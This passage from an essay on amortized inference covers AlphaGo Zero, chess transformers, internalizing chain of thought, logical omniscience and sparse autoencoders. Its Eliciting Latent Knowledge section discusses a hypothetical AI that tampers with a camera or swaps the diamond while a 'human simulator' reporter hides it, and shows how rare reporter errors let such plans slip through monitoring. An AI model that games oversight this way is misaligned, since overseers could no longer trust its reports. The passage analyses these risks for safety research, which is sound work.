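The sum, with its minus sign, equals the entropy of $\pi$ plus $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$. The search has already fixed $\pi$, so training can lower this part of the loss only by lowering the divergence. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search then spends 25%, 70% and 5% of its visits on them. The divergence is 0.35 nats, and training pushes the network toward the second move. This is amortization in a fairly literal sense, although the divergence takes the two distributions in the opposite order from variational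 inference.

After 40 days and 29 million games, the network without search had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the full system had 5,185. On this scale, a player with a 200-point advantage wins about 75% of games. If the Elo formula holds over such a large difference, the network alone would beat the full system about once in 200,000 games.

But the network alone was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan (3,144), the program that had used search to beat the European champion in 2015. Training had put a lot of search results into a single pass, yet the network was still far stronger with search than without it. One reason is that the search uses the same network, so whatever improves the network's answer also improves the search result it is trained to match, and the network can get much better without getting any closer to that target.

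AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only late in training, although human beginners at Go learn them early. In a ladder, one player chases the other's stones across the board, and each move forces the next, so the delay may reflect a lack of serial depth. Silver and colleagues call it surprising but don't test an explanation.

### Chess without search

A fixed teacher makes it easier to see how much of the gap training can close. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a top chess engine that searches, as the teacher. They had it estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single machine about 24 years. They trained transformers to predict the estimate from the position and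 the move.

The transformer scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. This takes one pass per move, perhaps 20 or 30 passes, but no explicit search through the opponent's replies.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |
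| Stockfish, 50 ms per move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% |

The largest transformer also reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. The teacher's 2711 should instead be compared with the transformer's rating against other programs on the site, which was only 2299. At 412 points weaker, the transformer should score less than a tenth of the points against its teacher. To explain why the transformer's rating was higher against people, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions that a program would play on, that the two groups of players rarely meet, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.

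The gains extend to new positions. Nearly every game soon reaches a position that the training data doesn't contain, and only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training. With only 10,000 games, the larger networks overfitted, as encoders for images can, but with a million games they did better than the smaller ones. At a fixed 9 million parameters, networks with eight layers solved 80% of a set of puzzles, compared with 55% for two layers and 41% for four. Going from 16 layers to 32 didn't help.

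Some of the transformer's failures have little to do with how much a single pass can compute. Its input is only the current position, so it can't detect when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw. It is also slow to finish won games. The training data labels every forced win as 100%, so a mate in three moves gets the same label as a mate in five, and the transformer may switch from one winning plan to another without finishing either. Ruoss and colleagues worked around both problems. For the second, they let Stockfish choose among the top moves once the game was clearly won, so the play wasn't entirely free of search. The occasional tactical mistakes that a chess master found in the transformer's games look more like an amortization gap.

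A better-suited network can shrink the gap at the same size. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) built a 240-million-parameter network that picks a move in one pass. It had a slightly higher rating than Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer and matched it on puzzles, using about a thirtieth of the computation. Most of the saving comes from not scoring each legal move separately. The two networks were also trained on different data.

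Monroe and Chalmers' comparison on identical data is more informative. For a bishop, a distant square on the same diagonal matters more than an adjacent square off that diagonal, so they tried three ways of representing how squares relate to each other. The most expressive one predicted the right move 1.8 percentage points more often than the simplest, a bigger gain than they got from doubling the network's size.

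### Training on questions and considered answers

The same method works for language models in principle. Developers can have a model reason at length about many questions, keep only the questions and final answers, and train the model to give those answers immediately. Some researchers informally call reasoning "un-amortization", and in that sense this training is the reverse of reasoning.

The training step is supervised learning on pairs of questions and answers, but the model produces the answers itself, using more computation than it will have when it later answers in a single pass. Nobody has to supply the correct answers, and a better model can produce better answers for the next round.

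Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a loop of this kind called iterated amplification and distillation. In the amplification step, a slow process produces a better answer than the model could give alone, for example by splitting a hard question into easier ones and using the model to answer each. In the distillation step, a faster model learns to approximate the result. The next amplification step then uses this faster model. The loop also uses human feedback, and the slow process can rate answers instead of writing them.

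This is close to what AlphaGo Zero does, except that every game of Go ends with a result that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Most questions have no such result, so a mistake in the slow process can become a training target.

Early attempts with language models in 2024 had mixed results. Researchers had Llama-2-70B-chat answer each question several times with intermediate text, kept the majority answer, and trained the model to give it directly. On the task of joining the last letters of several words, accuracy on new examples rose from 30% to 98%, far above the 44.5% the model had reached with intermediate text. Training the model on the majority of its own direct answers raised accuracy to 69.5%, so more than half of the improvement did not require intermediate text. Ignoring irrelevant opinions in a prompt, judging which of two replies is better, and keeping track of a flipped coin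 also transferred to direct answers, with accuracy on the coin task rising from 56% to 76%.

Training did not transfer the results of reasoning to a single pass on school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The majority answers used as targets were right only 57% of the time, which may partly explain the failure.

### Removing the steps gradually

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, got further with mathematics by removing the reasoning a little at a time. They first trained a model to write out all the steps before the answer. Then they deleted the first few tokens of the steps from the training data, trained the model some more, and repeated this until only the answer was left. They tested the model only on new problems.

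| Task | Model | Trained on answers only | Steps removed gradually | Writing the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit by 4-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 9-digit by 9-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GSM8K | Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

The multiplication results are strong evidence that a network can have the capacity for a good function that ordinary training doesn't find. The network that multiplies 9-digit numbers has the same size and architecture as the one that gets every problem wrong, and only the route through training was different. (A product this long takes one pass per digit or so, which gives the network more serial computation than a single pass, but both versions have this advantage.)

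Capacity does seem to run out eventually. On 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small still needed some of the written steps, but its accuracy stayed above 70% when it left out enough steps to run four times faster.

On word problems, training put only part of the benefit of reasoning into a single pass, and how much varied widely by model. Mistral closed 43% of the performance gap between answering directly and writing out the steps. Phi-3, which did best of the three models when it wrote out the steps, closed only 7%.

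Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning through Internalization* that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a task from written steps and keep the ability as the steps are removed, even though learning the task directly is computationally hard. The task is to say whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of bits is odd or even. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* gives a similar result for the amount of data. Written steps reduce the number of examples needed for such a task from exponential to polynomial, and the number stays polynomial when training removes the steps.

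The ability can be fragile, though. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained transformers to keep a running total that wraps around like a clock, over as many as 25 steps. When the test inputs were drawn differently from the training inputs, accuracy fell as the transformers wrote fewer steps.

A likely reason is that every written step can resemble the training data even when the whole problem doesn't, as *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) explains. A network that answers in a single pass has to learn a function of the whole problem.

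That function may also reach the same answers by a quite different method from the written steps. With the number of parameters fixed, Tsilivis and colleagues had more success with wide networks than with deep ones, whereas deep networks should do best if the steps were carried out one after another in successive layers. They point out that all tasks of this type have parallel shortcuts, like the one for the shuffled cups, that need far fewer layers than steps. *LLMs do not think step by step in implicit reasoning* reports that when models answered without writing the intermediate steps, probes of their internal states detected hardly any trace of those steps, and that the ability to answer this way was unstable.

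### Learning from one's own long answers

*PaceReasoner* (Jia, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) brings the idea closer to AlphaGo Zero's loop. One model has a long mode, in which it reasons, and a short mode, in which it is supposed to answer immediately. The two modes share weights and keep learning together, and training uses no correct answers.

For each question, the model writes 15 responses and picks a mode for each. Every response earns a reward for following the format and a reward for agreeing with the other responses:

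$$(1-w)\,R_{\text{all}} + w\,R_{\text{long}}, \qquad w = s \cdot \frac{v_1 - v_2}{N}.$$

$R_{\text{all}}$ is 1 if the answer matches the majority of all the responses and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{long}}$ is the same for the majority of the long ones. The weight $w$ depends on how far training has progressed ($s$ rises from 0 to 1) and on how strongly the $N$ long answers agree. The counts of the two most common long answers are $v_1$ and $v_2$. If ten long responses split six, three and one, then $w$ is 0.15 halfway through training. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is confidently wrong, training will still reinforce the wrong answer.

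A third reward encourages short answers, but becomes a penalty when they make up more than half of the batch. This keeps short answers from crowding out the long responses that the short mode should be learning from. Without this control, direct accuracy on GSM8K was 17% instead of 39%.

The table compares the result for Qwen3-4B-Base with direct answers from the ordinary release of Qwen3-4B, which had different training after the same base.

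| Benchmark | Ordinary release, direct | PaceReasoner, direct | PaceReasoner, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 76.7% | 80.2% | 80.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 37.8% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 18.2% | 39.8% | 77.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 18.4% | 39.1% | 93.7% |

Jia and colleagues emphasize a comparison with other ways of training on the same questions, chiefly one that rewards agreement with the majority answer. This model's average accuracy in short mode was 36% after that training and 49% after PaceReasoner. The untrained model averaged 25%, but this figure is hard to interpret. The untrained model largely did not follow the instruction to be brief, and wrote an average of 369 tokens before its "short" answers. It also scored 11.6% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, so many of its answers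 were probably in the wrong format.

In mathematics, the trained model's direct answers were about twice as accurate as those of the ordinary release, but still far less accurate than the trained model's reasoned answers. Training also raised accuracy with reasoning, from 50% to 77% on MATH-500 and from 60% to 94% on GSM8K. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, the trained model's direct answers were almost as accurate as its reasoned ones, but the ordinary release already answered those questions about as well without reasoning.

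The results in the table are for the questions the model practiced on, although it never saw the correct answers. Jia and colleagues also tested the model on new questions and found that most of the gain extended to them. After practice on GSM8K, direct accuracy on MATH-500 was 36.8%, 3 points lower than after practice on MATH-500 itself. After practice on common sense, direct accuracy on GPQA was 34.7%, about 2 points lower than after practice on GPQA.

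The mathematics test is better evidence than GPQA. The trained model scored only 5 points higher than the untrained one, but it wrote almost nothing before each answer, while the untrained model wrote about 400 tokens. The gain on GPQA probably comes mostly from learning to answer in the right format, because practice on everyday common sense is unlikely to have taught the model graduate-level science.

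The remaining shortfall in mathematics doesn't show how much a single pass could hold. The model went through the 500 MATH-500 questions 15 times and still answered 60% of them wrongly in short mode. It could surely have memorized 500 answers if Jia and colleagues had trained it to reproduce them, though that wouldn't have helped with new questions. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives, so it has nothing to reward when the model's direct attempts at a problem are never right.

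Direct answers also improve from one generation of models to the next without distillation.

### Rules and pairings

Whether gains extend to new cases may depend on whether the cases follow a rule. *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (Jhingran, 2026) studies this using ten examples in the prompt, such as "walk → walked", as the slow procedure instead of a chain of thought. The model can work out from the examples what to do with the next word, but it has to process them again for every new word.

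Jhingran left GPT-2 unchanged and trained a small additional network to replace the examples. This network receives a summary of them, computed once, and then adjusts the activations in a middle layer of GPT-2 for each new word. GPT-2 can then answer after reading just two or three tokens instead of 42 to 50. Jhingran tested it on word pairs that training had not included in either direction. Here are some of the results for GPT-2-XL:

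| Task | Ten examples in the prompt | Trained adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Present to past | 88% | 80% |
| Present to "-ing" form | 89% | 84% |
| Singular to plural | 75% | 68% |
| Past to present | 13% | 85% |
| Plural to singular | 48% | 78% |
| Word to its opposite | 80% | 35% |

Most verbs form the past tense by a rule, so practice on some verbs helps with the rest. Opposites don't follow a rule, so learning that "hot" goes with "cold" doesn't help with "tall". When a task follows a rule, a network can learn about rare cases from frequent ones, but it has to learn each arbitrary pair from that pair's own few examples. This fits the amortization account and may also help explain why multiplication, which follows one procedure for all numbers, transferred so much better than word problems in the experiments by Deng and colleagues.

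In two of these tasks, the fast method is much better than the slow one. GPT-2 can change past tense to present, but ten examples usually fail to convey that this is the task. As with chains of thought, the slow method isn't guaranteed to be optimal, so the measured gap can be negative.

Jhingran concludes that the adjustment can trigger an ability the model has but can't store a lookup table the model lacks. This can't fully explain the failure on opposites, because GPT-2-XL gets 80% of them right with examples in the prompt. It must already know most of the pairs, and the adjustment failed to make it recall them. Doubling both the width of the added network and the amount of training, with opposites as the only task, raised accuracy by just one point. The main experiment tested only one relation without a rule, opposites, with 160 pairs in all, so the contrast between rules and pairings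 needs testing on more relations.

The gains extend to new words but not to new tasks. When Jhingran trained the added network on three tasks and tested it on a fourth, it got between 0% and 3% right, even when the fourth task was as regular as forming the past tense.

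## Does a model know what it can conclude only by reasoning?

In the blood-test example, someone who has learned how common slow clearance is and how often each kind of patient gets a high result can work out that a high result makes slow clearance 50% likely. They may still guess 90% at first, because that is the share of patients with slow clearance who get a high result. Whether they already know the right figure when they make that guess depends on what we count as knowing. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about twice as many of Greenblatt's competition problems when it reasoned first as when it answered immediately, and whether it already knew the answers to the extra problems depends on the same thing.

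### Three candidates

On the narrowest definition, a model knows what it can produce in a single pass. On a broader one, it knows what it can work out within a stated inference budget, such as 12,000 tokens. On the broadest, it knows everything that follows from what it has learned, even if no feasible computation could derive it.

In a variational autoencoder, these correspond to the three distributions in the decomposition of the inference gap.

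| What the model knows | Counterpart in variational inference | Does the person know the 50% figure? |
|---|---|---|
| What a single pass yields | Encoder's output | Only if they would give it at once |
| What inference within a budget yields | Per-instance optimum | If they can work it out in, say, two minutes |
| Everything that follows from what it has learned | True posterior | Yes, even if they never work it out |

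The amortization gap separates the first row from the second, and the approximation gap separates the second from the third. The comparison with language models is loose, partly because they generally have no agreed true posterior. Also, $q^*$ is the best member of a fixed family, so more optimization steps can't improve on it. A larger token budget, however, may let a language model reach more conclusions. The second candidate also doesn't always include everything in the first, because reasoning sometimes replaces a correct direct answer with a wrong one.

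### Logical omniscience

Philosophers noticed a problem with the broadest candidate long before language models existed. In an analysis that Jaakko Hintikka advocated from 1962, a person knows something if it is true in every possible world consistent with the person's information. Suppose that $P$ is true in all those worlds and that $Q$ follows logically from $P$. Then $Q$ is also true in all of them, so the person knows $Q$, however long the proof. On this analysis, people therefore know all the logical consequences of what they know, which is called logical omniscience.

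In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, Hintikka (1975) addressed the objection that assuming logical omniscience makes the approach unrealistic, and agreed that the assumption is "obviously mistaken". *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* explains that the analysis even implies that everyone knows every tautology (a sentence that is true by logic alone), regardless of its length or the person's time and memory.

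A model that has learned the axioms of a mathematical theory would therefore know every theorem that follows from them, including theorems nobody has derived. Saying that an autoencoder knows its true posterior is the probabilistic version of this claim. It treats the answer to an intractable integral as known because the numbers that determine it are available.

One solution is to use two notions of belief. Hintikka had mentioned, without favoring it, a reading on which his formulas describe what follows from a person's knowledge instead of the knowledge itself. Levesque (1984) built on this reading in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* because he thought AI researchers had never adequately characterized the kind of belief a "knowledge base" contains. He called the beliefs an agent actually holds explicit, and everything that follows from them implicit. Logical omniscience applies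 only to implicit belief. In Levesque's logic, an agent can explicitly believe $P$ and "if $P$ then $Q$" without explicitly believing $Q$.

*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* extends this logic to several agents with beliefs about each other's beliefs. It also introduces a second logic, in which agents must be aware of a concept before they can have beliefs about it. Its logics are meant to model the beliefs of people or machines with limited reasoning abilities.

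A direct answer is a reasonable counterpart of an explicit belief, and the broadest candidate corresponds to implicit belief. But implicit belief covers very different cases. Anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic has implicit beliefs about the prime factors of 3,599, which are 59 and 61, and about those of every 600-digit number. Factoring 3,599 takes a few seconds if you notice that it is one less than 60 squared, while factoring a 600-digit number can be so hard that much of today's encryption relies on the difficulty.

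These cases differ in their budget, so a claim that a language model knows something is incomplete unless it specifies a budget. The right budget depends on why we are asking. To find out whether a deployed model could work out something dangerous, we should allow at least as much reasoning as it will have in use. To find out whether a fact influenced the model's next word, a single pass is enough.

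### Eliciting latent knowledge

The choice of definition matters when people rely on a model to tell them what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

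Some of those sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video still looks fine. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor seems to "know" about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted the video correctly. They want to train a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

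The training data can include only situations that people understand well enough to label. At least two kinds of reporter would fit this data perfectly. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers on all the training examples, but when people can't detect the tampering, the human simulator outputs that the diamond is safe.

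Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works in the worst case. Someone proposes a method, and someone else tries to describe a coherent situation, however unlikely, in which the trained model gives a clearly wrong answer despite knowing better. One such situation is enough to reject the method. The complete model, including the reporter, must also take about as much computation to train and run as the predictor alone. Christiano and colleagues found counterexamples to all the simple methods they analyzed, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at about 50%.

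### Inference the predictor hasn't done

The standard depends on what it means for the predictor to know something. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally, but they list signs that together make a clear case of it, without claiming that the signs are necessary. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably correlates with the fact, and that this correlation helps the model achieve a lower loss. This sign concerns computation that the model has carried out, so their notion of knowledge is much closer to the single-pass candidate than to logical omniscience.

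Their treatment of unfinished inference is consistent with this. In their main test case, the predictor does inference in a Bayes net and an honest reporter translates the results. They point out that exact inference can be very hard and that a realistic predictor would approximate it. If the predictor doesn't recognize the tampering, the direct translator gives the wrong answer too. They also consider an encrypted message that would take a prohibitive amount of computation to decipher. The direct translator and the human simulator might both be unable to answer a question about its contents.

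One of their proposals shows how a reporter might go beyond what the predictor has computed. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which comes at the end of the predictor's computation, so they suggest penalizing reporters that rely on late stages. But a reporter with unlimited computation would then read only the earliest stages and redo the rest itself. They therefore also penalize the reporter's own computation, which favors reporters that reuse inferences the predictor has already made.

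They expect step-by-step reasoning to need no special treatment, because a deduction inside the predictor is like one more update in approximate inference, and a reporter can translate it. They think the problem is harder when the predictor uses an inner model to decide what to write in a "cognitive scratchspace", which could be pen and paper. This sounds a lot like a chain of thought. Latent knowledge can arise both in the inner model and in whatever algorithm runs on the scratchspace, and a solution would have to elicit it from both. They leave this problem until someone has solved the simpler one.

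Amortization weakens the argument that a model must know what causes an outcome to predict it accurately. In the Bayes net, if tampering is the reason for the predicted video, the inferred probabilities must reflect the tampering. But a neural network that has often seen a sequence of actions followed by a normal-looking video could learn to predict the video without computing why it looks normal. When transformers answered multi-step questions immediately, probes found hardly any trace of the intermediate steps. Christiano and colleagues allow that a realistic predictor may use simple heuristics and correlations, and by their criteria such a predictor probably wouldn't know about the tampering. That may be correct, but the people who rely on the reporter still wouldn't find out about the tampering.

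A literal amortization gap appears in an appendix, where Christiano and colleagues make the predictor a variational autoencoder. One network predicts the latent variable $z$ from the early footage and the actions. An encoder infers $z$ from the same information plus the later footage, and a decoder turns $z$ into video. During training, the reporter reads a $z$ sampled from the encoder's output. If the encoder's $z$ for an unusual video describes an intact camera, when per-instance optimization would have found the tampering, even a perfect translation of $z$ is wrong. This problem doesn't directly apply to plans that the system hasn't yet carried out. There is no later footage for them, so $z$ comes from the first network, whose output is the model's prior and doesn't approximate anything else in the model.

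### What can a read-out of one pass show?

Reporters and probes both read a network's internal state. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. If a conclusion takes more computation than one pass performs, a simple read-out of that pass won't find it. A negative result is therefore evidence about what the pass computed, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't reach the conclusion.

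This is an inference, but it follows almost directly from the definitions, and earlier experiments provide examples. Claude Opus 4.5 got most two-hop questions wrong without reasoning and nearly all of them right with it. Suppose a researcher probed its activations at the end of such a question and found no sign of the answer. Concluding that the model doesn't know the answer would be natural but badly misleading, because the model could probably give it after a few hundred tokens of reasoning. In the transformer that Zhang and colleagues studied, a probe might find the intermediate entity but not the second fact.

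The limit holds strictly only for simple probes. Early layers still contain the whole question, so a large enough probe could learn to work out the answer by itself. A positive result from such a probe may therefore reflect the probe's computation instead of the model's. The direct answer can also understate what the model computed in a single pass, and a probe could then find what the answer leaves out.

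A better test would read the activations at many points along a chain of thought, because the answers models give when forced to stop partway suggest that much of the reasoning happens in the middle of the chain. Even then, a negative result would apply only to the sampled chains.

### Rare errors in a trained reporter

A trained reporter is also an amortized system, because it uses one set of parameters for all questions and situations. If its errors are concentrated in rare cases, as those of document encoders and direct answers are, they will fall on the unusual situations that a worst-case standard is meant to cover. This is an inference from those results, not a finding about trained reporters.

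It is also a different worry from the human simulator. Training might produce a reporter that generally translates the predictor's knowledge honestly but translates rare situations badly, because common situations determined most of its parameters.

Such errors could be much more common in use than in testing, because the system searches for plans that look good. Suppose it considers 10,000 plans, of which ten involve an unfamiliar kind of tampering. The reporter is wrong about 0.1% of the ordinary plans and 40% of the tampering ones. It makes about 14 errors, for an accuracy of 99.86%, but four of those errors are tampering plans that it clears. If the faked videos from those four plans look slightly better than any genuine one, the system will choose one of the four every time.

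The best reason to doubt that errors will gather in this way is that translation may follow a rule. In Jhingran's experiments, practice on some verbs carried over to others because the past tense is regular. If the same simple translation works for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of tampering, a reporter could learn it from the familiar ones. Christiano and colleagues find this generalization plausible, but they can't rely on it in the worst case. They argue that the translation may become more complicated as the predictor's model of the world grows, with no obvious upper limit.

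Their practical suggestions would help to some extent. One is to include deliberately tricky examples in training, which gives rare situations more weight. Another is to train many different reporters and treat a plan as problematic if any of them reports tampering. If five reporters each miss 40% of the tampering independently, all five miss only about 1% of it. If they share blind spots, which is likely when they learn from the same data, the figure stays near 40%.

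The usual remedy for amortization error is to compute more on the individual case, for example by letting the reporter reason at length about a suspicious plan. This conflicts with the demand that the complete model run about as fast as the predictor alone, and with the penalties on the reporter's computation meant to favor honest translation.

### Features that sparse autoencoders miss

For one widely used tool, the sparse autoencoder, researchers have both proved that a gap exists and measured its effects. Each feature in its dictionary $D$ is a direction, and the code $\alpha$ lists how strongly each one is present in an activation $x$. A good code reconstructs the activation accurately with few active features, so it makes this loss small:

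$$\ell(\alpha) = \|x - D\alpha\|^2 + \lambda \|\alpha\|_1.$$

The last term adds up the sizes of the entries in the code, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Sparse coding, the per-instance method, searches for the best code for each activation. A sparse autoencoder instead computes a code in one step, $f(x) = \sigma(Wx + b)$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately, such as setting negative numbers to zero. With the dictionary fixed, the amortization gap is

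$$\ell(f(x)) - \min_\alpha \ell(\alpha).$$

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* notes that the latent object here is a code, not a posterior distribution. The rest of the definition is unchanged, so this gap can't be negative, unlike a language model's single-pass shortfall.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that such an encoder must have an amortization gap when there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active at once. The gap exists even when a search could recover the right code.

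A small invented example shows why. Three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. At most two are active at once, and their strengths are never negative. Each point in the plane then has exactly one valid code, because it lies either on one of the three directions or between two neighboring ones. For an activation made of two units of feature 1 and one unit of feature 2, a search finds the code (2, 1, 0). An encoder that measures how far the activation points along each direction gets 1.5, 0 and −1.5. It then sets the negative value to zero, so its code is (1.5, 0, 0), which leaves out feature 2.

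Changing the weights can't fix this. To read off feature 1 correctly, the encoder's first row of weights would have to give 1 for direction 1, and 0 for directions 2 and 3 so that those features don't interfere. These results would add up to 1, but they must add up to zero because the three directions do. The same problem arises whenever a linear map has to produce more numbers than its input has dimensions, because those numbers can't all vary independently.

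The theorem applies to encoders that must handle every possible sparse code. O'Neill and colleagues note that it is compatible with earlier proofs that simple encoders can succeed on particular kinds of data. The theorem also doesn't determine how large the gap is, so they measured the gap's effects on artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. Their score was the average correlation between the features' true and inferred strengths, where 1 is perfect.

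The cleanest comparison gave all methods the true dictionary, so only the encoding differed. Encoders with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the sparse autoencoder's. A search that started from the sparse autoencoder's codes did best. When the methods had to learn the dictionary too, full sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the others. Its advantage was largest where theory predicts that a search can recover the codes. In a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, the gap was even wider.

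The results on a real language model were different. O'Neill and colleagues trained three encoders, each with a dictionary of 16,896 features, on 768-dimensional activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. To judge how interpretable a feature was, they had GPT-4o describe it from examples that activated it. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the description to predict which new examples would activate the feature.

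| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active features | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | About 0.6 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Per-instance sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | About 0.6 |

Per-instance sparse coding had the highest reconstruction error and was no more interpretable than the sparse autoencoder. It also used far fewer features, so the errors aren't directly comparable. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they trained it poorly, since they hadn't optimized their version for this scale and allowed only 100 search steps per batch. The encoder with a hidden layer did better than the sparse autoencoder on all three measures, although 22% of its features never became active, compared with 11% of the sparse autoencoder's. Each method learned its own dictionary, so the differences between them don't measure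 the amortization gap alone.

Researchers originally kept these encoders simple because they worried that more powerful ones, like elaborate probes, might find features the language model doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues think this restriction is excessive, because the activations already result from many layers of computation. Their interpretability score can't settle the question, because a feature can be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it.

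A read-out can therefore miss a feature that the pass did compute. If a sparse autoencoder shows no active feature for deception, the encoder may have dropped it, as it dropped feature 2 in the plane. Searching for a better code with the same dictionary can check for this, and it takes relatively little compute when limited to a few important activations. These experiments don't show whether the missed features tend to be the rare ones, because all features were equally common in the main artificial datasets.
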